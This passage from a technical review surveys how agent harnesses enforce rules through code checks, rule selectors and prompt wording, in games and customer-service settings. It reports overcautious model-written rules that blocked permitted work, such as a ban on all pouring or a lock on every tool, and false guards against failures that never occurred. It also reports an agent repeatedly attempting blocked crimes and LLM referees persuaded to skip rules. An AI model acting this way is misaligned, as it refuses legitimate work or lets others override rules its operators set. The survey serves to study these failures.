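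A rule can also be too strict to be useful. The o1 model turned a vague guideline about not pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. For the self-driving car, o1 wrote a rule that forced a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The hand-written version adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

Yu and colleagues found that models often make mistakes when they turn a written policy into code. Their system had a model extract rules from two companies' policies, then tested them for structural faults, such as a reference to information that the relevant tool doesn't use. It had to repair or reject 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools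 the agent needed for authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule would have made the agent ask for confirmation before merely looking up a flight's status.

Some faults in a rule show up only when it runs. Yu and colleagues therefore replayed their rules over recorded conversations from an agent without checks and looked at what the rules would have blocked in the successful ones. During development, they found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in those successful conversations. A game developer could do the same with recordings of games that the agent won.

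With the repaired rules, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, while task success stayed the same or improved. In a separate banking test, however, a rule that let the agent pay only accounts the user had named or paid before also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

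*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested an external check with five models on customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, task success did not differ significantly from task success without the check. Four of the five models completed more tasks with this feedback than with a refusal alone.

### What the check doesn't know

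A check, like a code trigger, can use only the information its program has, so it can't respond to an enemy that no unit has seen.

The current action alone may also not show whether it breaks a rule. For example, an agent might be allowed to email customers but not to send them text from a confidential file, and the email may not show where its text came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes a monitor that tracks which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each action.

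Sometimes the code can look up the information it needs to enforce a rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added checks that read an airline's database before an agent changed it. In 78% of the failures they observed with an inexpensive agent, the database ended up in the wrong state without any error message to alert the agent. The checks prevented a known class of these errors but did not guarantee that the agent would complete its task. They added little in a retail system whose tools already blocked forbidden changes. Most games also block illegal moves, so an extra check is more useful for preventing legal moves that the player should avoid.

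Checks also work better for prohibitions than for required actions. Code can easily enforce G4 by refusing an early attack, but refusing orders won't make the agent send out a scout, as G5 requires. The program would have to give that order itself, and with enough rules like G5, the code would be playing much of the game.

### Guards against failures that never happened

Some developers have a model write the guards instead of writing them by hand. In *AutoHarness*, for example, a model writes the code that checks its moves. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a model looks for failures in games that contain none.

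Five models received records of a simple board game, with every move labelled legal or illegal, and a menu of four guards they could switch on. One guard blocked a "special-rule violation" that could not occur in normal play. Each model saw several versions of the records, for a total of 60 runs per condition.

| Records shown to the model | Runs in which it switched on the guard |
|---|---|
| A real violation, inserted by the researchers | 60 of 60 |
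| Only legal moves, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |

In those 15 runs, the models treated the repeated squares as evidence of a violation, although the records labelled every move legal. This game had no rule restricting repetition, though some real board games have one. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the mistake.

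Any one of three changes eliminated the mistake. No false guards appeared in 180 runs with patterns that didn't resemble a familiar game rule. None appeared in 60 runs with an added sentence stating that the labels were authoritative and the rules complete, or in 60 runs where the instructions no longer presupposed that the games contained failures.

A common way to judge guards is to count the failures that remain. For a set of guards *H* and a set of recorded games *D*, the score is

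$$S(H, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} \mathbf{1}[\text{no failure remains in } e \text{ with guards } H]$$

If every recorded move is legal, the score is already 1 without any guards. A guard that does nothing leaves it at 1, so the score gives no reason to reject that guard or remove it later.

The researchers then let the models add guards over four rounds. They kept any guard that didn't lower the score, and they never removed one. The false guard was in one of 60 runs after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth, even though the instructions no longer presupposed failures. It entered at a rate of about 5% per round. By the formula for repeated decisions, that rate gives 19% over four rounds, close to the 18% observed.

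The remedy was to accept a guard only if the model could point to a real failure that the guard prevented. With this requirement, no run adopted the false guard, and all 60 still adopted the guards they needed. The false guard in this experiment blocked no legal moves, so it only made the program more complicated. In a real game, a guard against repeated squares could block good moves.

### Which rules code can enforce

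In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested external checks in a simulated town where ten agents can talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. All ten ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok town had been exceptionally violent.

In one study, with five runs per condition, agents committed 191 crimes when nothing enforced the rules. When the program punished agents after a proven report, they committed 267 crimes if proof was uncertain and 260 if every valid report led to a conviction. When code blocked all four criminal actions, agents committed no crimes but made 37 attempts, 36 of them by one agent whose profile told it to create conflict. That agent kept trying even though its prompt had truthfully explained that the attempts would fail.

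Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that code can enforce a rule by construction when a program can always decide whether an action breaks it. Their program could determine which agent had requested which action and how often that agent had done it before, but not whether a permitted message would mislead or manipulate the agent that read it. For such harms, they say, people still need to train models well and monitor their behaviour.

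Two of the researchers designed the record-keeping system they tested, and all three designed its rule language. They registered their plans in advance and published every run. They did not measure how much useful work such checks might block. Their strict condition removed only four of 39 available actions, all plainly harmful. In an earlier study, one of the three towns with the strict check still collapsed because most of its agents ran out of energy.

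The same distinction applies in Werewolf. A program can always decide whether the witch is allowed to use her poison tonight. But a rule that she must have good reason to suspect her target needs someone to interpret what the other players have said and judge whether they were lying.

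## Who should judge whether a rule applies, the program or the model

As the Werewolf witch's poison shows, something has to decide whether a conditional rule applies at a given moment. Developers can arrange this in three ways. For example, rule G2 in the invented strategy game calls the soldiers home when an enemy soldier comes within six squares of the base. The harness can compute the distance and add the rule when the enemy is close enough. It can instead make a separate model call that reads the situation and the rules and returns the ones that apply. Or it can keep the sentence "If an enemy soldier is within six squares of the base, order all soldiers back" in the prompt on every turn, so that the acting model judges the condition and chooses its move in the same answer.

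Any judge can miss a rule that applies or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. Let *p* be the share of turns on which the rule applies, *m* the chance of a miss on those turns, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on the others. If a miss costs *L*ₘ, a false alarm costs *L*_f and each judgement costs *k*, the expected cost per turn is

$$p\,m\,L_m + (1-p)\,f\,L_f + k$$

When a rule's trigger is rare, a model's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose the enemy is near on five of a game's 100 turns, and the model judges correctly 90% of the time whether or not the enemy is near. On average, it misses the threat on 0.5 turns per game but raises 9.5 false alarms, so the soldiers march home for no reason about twice as often as they do for a good one. Code that compares two recorded numbers makes neither mistake and takes almost no compute, but many conditions can't be checked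 this way.

### Parlant's selector

*Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes a system that uses a separate model call to judge whether a rule applies. All three authors work for Emcie, which develops Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-service agents. In Parlant, a developer writes each rule, or guideline, as a when/then pair, such as "when the agent discusses the weather, then it uses metric units". The condition is free text, so ordinary code can't test it.

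When a customer sends a message, the selector reads the conversation, the agent's profile, a glossary, recent tool results and all the guidelines. It scores each guideline from 1 to 10 on how strongly it applies at that moment, and the program activates those that score 6 or more. Another model call then writes the reply with only the active guidelines in its prompt. That call also uses the scores to settle conflicts between guidelines, which is a little odd because a score reflects how strongly a guideline applies, not how much harm breaking it would do.

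Checking the condition is not enough. Karov and colleagues give the example of two guidelines that both apply when a customer is ordering a pizza. One tells the agent to offer a two-for-one deal, and the other forbids it to recommend pineapple. The agent should make the offer once but respect the ban until the order is finished. The selector therefore works through up to four questions:

1. Does the condition hold now?
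2. Is the action a one-time action or a continuing one?
3. If it is a one-time action, has the agent already done it?
4. If so, has the condition stopped holding since then and become true again?

A continuing guideline stays active for as long as its condition holds. A one-time guideline that the agent has already carried out becomes active again only if the answer to the last question is yes. The scouting rule in the invented game works in much the same way, except that the program records what it has sent the agent, whereas Parlant's selector has to infer this from the conversation each time.

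Under the selector's prompt, prohibitions also count as continuing, while an instruction to say one particular thing counts as one-time. A combined action counts as continuing if any part of it is. The selector should treat a partly completed one-time action as finished, so an agent that was meant to send an address and a phone number might send only the address.

Each tool belongs to at least one guideline, and the agent can call it only while one of its guidelines is active. Tool results can activate further guidelines, for example when a location lookup shows that the customer is in Europe. The program controls access to the tools, but that control depends on a model's judgement of which guidelines apply. If the selector wrongly activates a guideline about refunds, the refund tool becomes available. If it misses that guideline, the agent can't issue a refund, even to a customer who deserves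 one.

The "attentive reasoning queries" of the title are questions on a fixed form that the model fills in for each guideline. Before giving a score, the model copies out the condition, explains whether it holds, copies out the action and notes whether the agent has already done it. This is meant to put the rule's text right next to the decision, since models tend to recall recent text better.

Karov and colleagues tested the form in 87 scenarios, running each five times on 2024 versions of GPT-4o. In 22 scenarios they tested only the selector, which passed if it chose exactly the right set of guidelines. In the other 65 they tested the whole agent, mainly using a model to judge its replies.

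| How the model reasoned | Selector alone | Whole agent | All scenarios | Average output of the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 70.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% | 48 tokens |
| Free reasoning | 80.9% | 87.8% | 86.1% | 405 tokens |
| Fixed form | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 289 tokens |

Every version used conditional guidelines and a selector, so the test compares ways of reasoning and can't show whether selecting guidelines works better than giving the agent all of them. Even the comparison of reasoning is fairly weak, because the form beat free reasoning by fewer than four of the 87 scenarios, and its prompts included examples with the reasoning filled in, while the other prompts showed only final answers. Karov and colleagues call for a retest on scenarios they did not use while developing the form.

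The selector's own score is better evidence about who should judge. Its best version chose the wrong set of guidelines in about one run in six. A current model would probably do better, but a developer who adds a selector should measure its mistakes separately. The extra calls also take time, which matters in a real-time game like the one in *GUIDE*.

### One rule in four wordings

When the acting model judges whether a rule applies, the rule's wording may affect whether the model detects the condition. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* on 86 coding tasks from ten projects. They added one line to the end of each project's rules file, requiring a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. McMillan had used the same kind of rule to study how compliance fades.

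Tsuchida and colleagues tested four wordings of the line, running each task three times per wording. They ran the two Claude models in Claude Code and the two open models in another harness, qwen-code. They counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

| Wording | The rule in short | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
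|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mark every function you add or change | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason | The same, because an audit system needs the mark | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional | If you add or change a function, mark it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition | Never add or change a function without marking it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did significantly worse than both the direct wording and the wording that gave a reason for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. For Sonnet 5, the gap between direct and conditional wording was 36 percentage points. Giving a reason made no real difference to Opus 5, hurt Sonnet 5 and helped gpt-oss-120b. A team whose members use different agents therefore can't assume that one wording will work for all of them.

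Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. That may be right, but the direct wording also contains the condition, in the phrase about functions the agent adds or changes, so the agent has to notice that it is changing a function under either wording. The experiment therefore shows that opening with "if" can lower compliance, but not what would happen if the model didn't have to judge the condition.

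The condition was also true in nearly every session. The researchers dropped the sessions in which the agent touched no Python function, about 7% of the total, so the results are weak evidence about a rule that applies on only five turns in 100. They tested only one sentence per style, so its particular wording could explain part of a gap between styles. The rule also required only a harmless marker comment, and an agent that skips a comment might still take more care over a rule against deleting a database.

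Even so, the results suggest a way to combine code triggers with better wording, although nobody tested it in these experiments. Code can check the condition and then insert a direct instruction. Once the program has found an enemy soldier five squares from the base, it can write, "An enemy soldier is five squares from the base. Order all soldiers back this turn," instead of a rule that starts with "If an enemy soldier". Stating the fact first gives the model something to check, which matters because agents can obey a confident instruction that is wrong, as Zhang, Kweon and Han found. A fair test would insert the conditional and direct wordings at the same moments in the same games.

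### Why prohibitions can score badly and still help

Sonnet 5 followed the prohibition in only 17.3% of sessions. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, prohibitions helped agents fix bugs and some positive instructions got in the way. Both results can be true because *Guardrails Beat Guidance* counted solved tasks, while Tsuchida and colleagues measured how often agents followed rules. An agent may ignore a prohibition most of the time and still solve more tasks because of the times it obeys. It may also follow a positive instruction every time and waste effort on it.

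The prohibitions also differed in how much work they required. An agent saves work by obeying a ban on reorganising unrelated code, but must do extra work to obey a ban on changing a function without adding a comment. Although the second rule begins with "never", compliance with it is poor evidence of how agents treat an ordinary ban.

A much broader test, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that agents ignore bans in general. It ran 12 models on 60 coding jobs, three times each, with 25 to 35 rules per job. Agents broke rules that forbade or capped something in 20.8% of cases, and rules that required an action or set a minimum in 23.8%.

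Agents also followed conditional rules reasonably well, in 79.7% of cases, compared with 76.0% for unconditional requirements and prohibitions. When the rules were grouped by subject, those about conditional logic scored 80.9%. Scores for individual models ranged from 78.1% to 88.2%, the narrowest spread of the six subjects.

This is the reverse of the order in the wording experiment, but Tsuchida and colleagues compared wordings of the same rule, while Huang and colleagues compared different rules. Huang's conditional rules may have asked for easier things. The study also left out cases in which a rule did not apply, so an agent that always carried out the "then" part would have scored very well on conditional rules.

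The 3.7-point difference is also small given how Huang and colleagues scored the rules. A model judge took part in about 87% of the verdicts. When the researchers tried a different judge on a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases in which both reached a clear verdict. On this evidence, agents can still follow a rule written as a condition. But the agents failed to follow about one in five of the conditional rules that applied, which is far too many when the action is dangerous.

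### Models that ask for help

The acting model could also decide for itself when to look something up. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, trained two small open models to do this with a method called KnowSelf, using ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

They started with recorded correct solutions and had the untrained model propose an action at every step. If its action was right, the training example contained only that action. If it was wrong but the model corrected it on a second try, the example also contained a marker for reflection and the model's revised reasoning. If both tries were wrong, the example contained a marker for knowledge, followed by a relevant piece of written advice. After training on these examples, the model could write either marker itself. Whenever it wrote the marker for knowledge,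 the harness fetched a piece of advice and let the model continue.

With KnowSelf, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.3% of the ALFWorld tasks and used written knowledge for 15% of its actions. Two other methods that trained the same model and gave it knowledge at every step reached 75.4% and 77.6%. Those methods differed from KnowSelf in other ways too, but Qiao and colleagues also tested a version of KnowSelf that gave knowledge at every step, and it did worse than the selective version. With the smaller model, Gemma 2B, it did worse even than a version that used knowledge selectively and never reflected.

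KnowSelf's results are some of the better evidence that showing a model less advice can improve its play. But reflection alone helped both models more than knowledge alone, so a lot of KnowSelf's success comes from giving the model a second try. The experiments covered only two small models. KnowSelf also requires training on records of correct actions, so developers who write prompt rules to avoid retraining a model would lose that advantage.

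Prompting a model to recognise its own needs can go wrong. In one example, OpenAI's o1 requested knowledge it did not need and then chose the wrong action. In another, DeepSeek-R1 relied on its own judgement, reconsidered and was still wrong. Both are selected cases with older models, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

KnowSelf is less suited to safety rules than to task advice, such as how to find a mug. It trains a model to request help when it would otherwise choose the wrong action. But a spending limit applies however confident the model is, and a model that is confident about an unauthorised purchase may not request help.

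### What coding tools let developers choose

Several coding tools let the developer choose what decides whether each rule applies. Windsurf's *Memories & Rules*, a guide to the editor now called Devin Desktop, lists four settings. An always-on rule goes into the system prompt with every message. A rule with a file pattern loads when the agent reads or edits a matching file, so code checks whether the rule applies. Under "model decision", the prompt contains only a description of the rule, and the agent opens the full text if it finds the description relevant. A manual rule loads when the user types its name.

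Cursor's *Rules* and Kiro's *Steering* describe the same four options, which JetBrains AI Assistant also has. Salesforce offers only always-on rules and file patterns, so the model plays no part in the choice. Claude Code also loads rules either always or by file pattern, but the model can decide to load a skill. VS Code lets the agent judge whether a rule is relevant only under its Local harness, which it will remove in February 2027.

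An agent that picks rules from their descriptions may never open the one it needs, and rewording a rule won't help if the agent never received it. VS Code's troubleshooting advice is to check whether the tool discovered the rule file, whether it included the file in the request, and whether the agent followed it.

File patterns are predictable and take little compute to check, but they only approximate the condition under which a rule applies. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* gives the example of a rule that requires certain input checks in the code that handles requests. The rule loads when the agent reads a file in the matching folder, even if the agent is only correcting a spelling mistake there. Loading it unnecessarily uses a few extra tokens and does little harm.

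A broken pattern can do more damage. According to Anthropic, a pattern with a misplaced bracket can match nothing, so a rule with no other pattern would never enter the prompt. If Claude Code can't read the settings at the top of the rule's file, it loads the rule in every session instead. Timing can also be a problem, because a rule can load when the agent writes to a matching file. An agent creating a new file has presumably written the first version before it sees the rule.

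Kiro recommends the always-on setting for security policies and suggests letting the model decide whether long, specialised guidance applies. This fits the cost formula, since missing a security rule can do serious harm and a false alarm usually doesn't. Even so, Cursor warns companies not to rely on such rules as their only security control, and Anthropic tells developers who need to block an action to use hooks, which are checks that run at set points in the agent's work.

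### Matching the judge to the trigger

The program should decide whether a rule applies when it already records everything the rule's condition depends on. The model is the better choice when the decision depends on the meaning of what somebody wrote.

| Trigger | Judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The player has less gold than a unit costs | Code | The game records both numbers |
| A visible enemy is within six squares of the base | Code | The program can compute the distance |
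| The agent is about to edit a payment file | Code | The harness has the file's path |
| The agent has already made a special offer | Code, if the harness logs offers | The log settles the question |
| A customer is asking for a refund without using the word | Model | Customers can phrase the request in countless ways |
| Another Werewolf player has begun to suspect the agent | Model | Only the conversation gives it away |

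Some triggers need both the model and the program. In Werewolf, a model could read each speech and record whether the speaker accused the agent, answering yes, no or unclear. Code could then count the accusations and, after the second, show the model a rule about changing tactics. Developers could check the model's entries against the transcript, and the program would keep a record of which rules it had already shown. This division makes sense given Parlant's results, where deciding whether to apply a guideline again was one of the main things that models got wrong with free reasoning and right with the form.

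A program can also wait for a particular event before calling a model. Devin supports this with hooks, which are shell commands or model prompts that run at events such as an attempted tool call. In Werewolf, code could detect that the witch is about to use her poison, and a model could then judge whether the conversation gives her good reason to suspect her target. The witch rarely used poison in the games that Gao and colleagues ran, so the extra call would hardly slow the game.

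## Whether prompt rules reduce invalid moves in games

Prompt rules can prevent invalid moves only where agents would otherwise make them. Agents almost never make invalid moves in some games, but in others the harness rejects most of the moves a weak model attempts.

### How often agents make invalid moves

*MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four text games. Secret Mafia is a six-player game similar to Werewolf. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate pick the right words from a board. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, three players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The table covers the final round.

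| Game | Games played | Games with an error | Errors | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | 399 invalid moves, 45 attempts to protect an eliminated player | Corrects most errors, but can end the game after a failed retry |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | 339 clues that gave away a word on the board | Ends the game |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | 114 badly formatted answers, 11 illegal troop numbers | Allows one retry, then ends the game |
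| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | None recorded | Changes the answer to "cooperate" |

The prisoner's dilemma rate is zero partly because of how the software treats invalid answers. The other rates are per game, so they look much worse than per-move rates would. If a game involves 30 decisions and errors are independent, an error rate of 2.3% per decision is enough for half of all games to contain an error. In Secret Mafia, a few agents made an unusually large share of the errors.

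*MINDGAMES* attributes the Secret Mafia errors to agents that had lost track of the game. A rule to protect only living players wouldn't help an agent that treats an eliminated player as alive, but an up-to-date list of survivors might. Extra memory can also make an agent play worse. When one team added a layer for memory and deduction, its agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The same design reached a 45% win rate after the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model.

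Other players' errors can make an agent look better than it is. Among Secret Mafia agents built on small open models, the top-ranked one made an error in four of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of the games, and 61 of those games ended because of an opponent's error. A rule that prevented invalid moves could therefore raise an agent's ranking without improving its strategy.

In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) tested six older models on positions from Ludo, a race game played with dice. The prompt explained the rules but didn't list the legal moves, so each model had to work out which pieces could move. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, while Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40% of the time. Qwen-Plus averaged 4%, but 43% in positions where a piece could overshoot the finish. Those positions accounted for more than 90% of its illegal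 moves, so a single rule about overshooting might have prevented nearly all of them.

The two models that followed the rules almost perfectly played very differently. DeepSeek-Chat tended to bring new pieces into play, and when it could either capture an opponent's piece or finish one of its own, it always captured. Haiku usually finished its pieces and rarely brought out new ones. Each of the six models chose the same move as a look-ahead search program only 40% to 46% of the time. Every model had the rules, and Ludo was probably in all of their training data, so we can't tell from this study how much the written rules helped.

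Models that reason before answering make fewer invalid moves. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models each play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Failure to produce a valid action within the allowed attempts ended 71.9% of games played by models without special training in reasoning, compared with 24.4% of those played by reasoning models.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that the share of legal moves was 4.72 times as high in positions close to a model's likely training data as in positions far from it. In the unfamiliar positions, every GPT model tested made illegal moves at least 70% of the time. A model that plays legally in a standard opening may therefore still need help making legal moves in an unfamiliar position or a newly invented game.

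The most recent figures come from *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), which had 12 models play out winning positions in Chinese chess against a strong program. When the harness showed the board and the legal moves after every turn, an average of 2.7% of games ended in a loss through invalid or missing commands. When it showed the board only once and the models had to follow the game from the moves, the figure rose to 27.6%. In the harder setting, the harness rejected 5% to 9% of the actions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 93% of those of Mistral Large 3. Newer versions have since replaced the first three, so today's best models may do better.

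### What AutoHarness measured

*AutoHarness*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition. The researchers had the same model write code to prevent such moves. For each game, the model wrote one function that proposes a move and another that tests whether a move is legal. A program ran the code in ten copies of the game until the code failed, then sent up to five of the failures back to the model for revision. The program kept several versions and chose which to revise next based on the share of each version's moves that were legal. This took an average of 14.5 rounds per game, but chess took 64.

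The finished code removed all illegal moves in tests on 145 games, with ten runs of 1,000 steps per game. In live play, the model proposes a move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, the harness prompts the model again, with a warning that the move was illegal. Across 16 one-player games, the average share of legal moves was 99.4% with the code and 94.1% without it. Even with the code, the model made some illegal moves in seven of the games.

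The checks also improved results. The researchers played 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games and 20 in each of the one-player games.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code checks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38.2% |
| Win rate against plain Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | Checked version did better in 12 of 16 games |
| Average reward in one-player games | 0.745 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.707, plain Flash 0.673 |

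The checked version did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, in nine of the 16 two-player games. In the one-player games, it earned a higher reward in eight and tied in five.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that played the one-player games without calling a model. These programs averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. At that setting, GPT-5.2 made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 games, so a legality check would have changed little in most of them.

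*AutoHarness* is strong evidence for code checks, but it doesn't measure what prompt rules add, because all the agents received the same optimised prompt and none received extra hand-written rules. The prompt already required each move to be one of the valid moves listed in the game information, even though the researchers had removed those lists from some games. Plain Gemini 2.5 Flash still made illegal moves about 6% of the time on average in the one-player games.

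The warning after a rejected move is also a conditionally activated prompt rule, so it may account for some of the improvement. The researchers could have tested this by rejecting illegal moves and asking again without explaining why.

### Warnings after a failed move

A warning usually leaves the rejected move in the transcript, where the model might copy it. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) tested this with very small models playing Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello. The harness recorded a failed move and why it failed, then asked for another move. Gumaan checked whether the model's most likely answer was the same move.

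The record's effect depended on how likely the model already was to play the move. It raised the repetition rate from 12% to 23% for moves that Gumaan had chosen, most of which the models considered unlikely, but lowered it from 66% to 32% for bad moves that the models ranked highly. In a real game, the rejected move is one the model has just chosen, so the record should usually help, though the model may still repeat the move fairly often.

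Gumaan then added an instruction not to repeat failed moves, which made no detectable difference. When two of the models played whole games, 72% of their failed moves were repeats of earlier failures without the instruction, and 71% were with it. When the models were asked again with no record of the failure, the share was 94%. When code banned the exact moves that had failed, repeats almost disappeared, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models chose other illegal moves.

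This is one of the few direct tests of a prompt rule in games, and its result is clearly negative. But the models in the whole-game test had at most about half a billion parameters and could barely play. Much larger models recover far better from rejected moves. In Chinese chess, the four strongest models that Chai and colleagues tested recovered at least 88% of the time.

### Adding rules or legal moves to the prompt

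Other comparisons add more useful text, but most measure success instead of invalid moves. *Witness* (2026) tests models on puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. One experiment added a hand-written card with the game's rules to the system prompt. Claude Opus then played much more efficiently in most cases, but models trained by reinforcement learning tended to overthink the rules and run out of space before writing a plan. The study also has a control text with generic guidance that reveals no rules.

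In *Baba Is You*, players change the rules of a puzzle by pushing words around the board. *Baba is LLM* (2025) reports that older models performed better when the prompt listed the rules currently in force, which they had struggled to work out themselves. The result supports telling an agent which rules are active, but not necessarily adding expert advice about how to play.

*Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest* (2025) compares prompting a game-testing model with an explanation of the rules, with examples, and with both. The model progressed slowly with the explanation alone and did notably better with the examples alone. With both, it got the highest game score and ran the most of the game's code. Adding rules to the examples seems to have helped, but a higher score doesn't show that the model made fewer invalid moves. The evaluation of the StarCraft II expert prompt has the same limitation.

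A harness can also list the legal moves instead of explaining the rules behind them. Kolasani and colleagues normally let models request such a list in chess. When they put it in every prompt instead, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 93.3% and Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7% to 68.3%, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. When the models had no access to the list, Grok 3 Mini's score fell to 36.7%, but o4-mini's rose to 86.7%. With the list available on request and the board in a different notation, o4-mini scored 95.0%. Each result comes from only 30 games.

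With a list of legal moves for the current position, the model only has to copy an entry, whereas with a rule such as "a pinned piece may not expose the king", it has to work out which moves the rule forbids. Code has to generate the list, however, and a developer who has that code can also use it to block illegal moves. In such a game, a written rule about legality does little except save retries.

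Prompt wording can still matter a great deal. Chai and colleagues had used different prompts in their two Chinese chess settings, so they reran some positions with the same prompt. On positions that GPT-5.5 had previously won, it won 39.7% of games with the board updates and extra commands and 38.1% without them. In the original restricted setting, which had a different prompt and different feedback, it won only 9.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the missing updates and commands, though the test doesn't identify which sentence in the prompt or message in the feedback was responsible.

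None of these studies compares how many invalid moves a capable agent makes with and without hand-written action rules in its prompt. They give reason to expect that rules help when the model doesn't know the game or has misunderstood one particular situation, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many invalid moves a checklist would prevent.

### When a player argues with the rules

A model acting as a referee has to recognise when a rule applies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this in chess. The prompt told models to check each position and, if it was illegal, to leave the evaluation empty and describe the problem. Depending on the model, they did so for 44.2% to 96.0% of 500 illegal positions. Code implementing the rules of chess had already identified all 500 as illegal.

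Rules are harder to apply when a player tries to talk the referee out of them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 models on the CoC-Seduce benchmark. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror role-playing game, players describe their actions in ordinary language and roll dice when an action carries a meaningful risk. The prompt stated this rule for rolling dice, and each model decided whether a described action needed a roll.

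Players sometimes described an action plainly and sometimes added a persuasive argument, for instance that rough bricks would make a wall easy to climb. The models made the wrong decision in about 4% of cases with a plain description and 17% of cases with a plausible but irrelevant argument. Claims of expertise and descriptions that played down the risk had smaller effects. Almost all the mistakes favoured the player by letting a risky action succeed without a roll. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones.

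All the models had the rule, so the study can't show how they would have judged without it. But it does show that a clear rule in the prompt can have less effect when another player argues against it. This could matter in Werewolf or Secret Mafia, where opponents benefit from persuading an agent that a rule doesn't apply. Such arguments wouldn't affect code that checks who is alive.

### An experiment that could settle the question

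A good test would use a game whose software can identify every legal move. Some of the rules should be new, because a model may already know ordinary chess or Ludo. Ludo with unusual rules for finishing and capturing would work well. An expert would write a checklist for the situations that cause the most errors, and the same model would play with five different prompts.

| Prompt | Added text | When the model sees it |
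|---|---|---|
| A | None | Never |
| B | Neutral text as long as the checklist | Every turn |
| C | The whole checklist | Every turn |
| D | The relevant rules from the checklist | Only while their triggers hold |
| E | Neutral text as long as those rules | Whenever D would show a rule |

If *M* is the invalid-action rate, the effects of the rules' content are

$$\Delta_{\text{always}} = M(C) - M(B), \qquad \Delta_{\text{on cue}} = M(D) - M(E)$$

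A negative value means the rules prevent invalid moves. Comparing C with D would show which method works better in practice. Comparing the two differences would show whether the rules' content has more effect when it appears on cue. All five prompts should include the same basic explanation of the game. Otherwise, the checklist might help only because it tells the model how the game works.

The experiment should also vary how the harness handles an invalid move. In one version, it would replace the move with a random legal one without warning the model, as Jain and Kumar did. In the other, it would reject the move, explain the error and ask again. In both, the researchers should count only the model's first proposal on each turn. The second version would show whether a checklist still helps once code blocks invalid moves, for example by reducing retries or increasing wins. Running both versions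 with and without a list of legal moves would show whether the rules add anything to that list.

Researchers should first test every prompt on the same isolated positions, including some where no rule applies and a false reminder could do harm. They can then run whole games to see whether fewer invalid moves lead to more wins, or whether the agent just becomes slower or too cautious.

The number of positions depends on how often the model makes mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the invalid-action rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each prompt needs roughly

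$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent decisions. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 decisions per prompt. For a stronger model whose rate falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, it takes about 9,400. The experiment should therefore include both weaker and stronger models, since a checklist that prevents many errors in a small model may have almost nothing to prevent in a large one.

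## Whether prompt rules reduce unsafe and unauthorised actions
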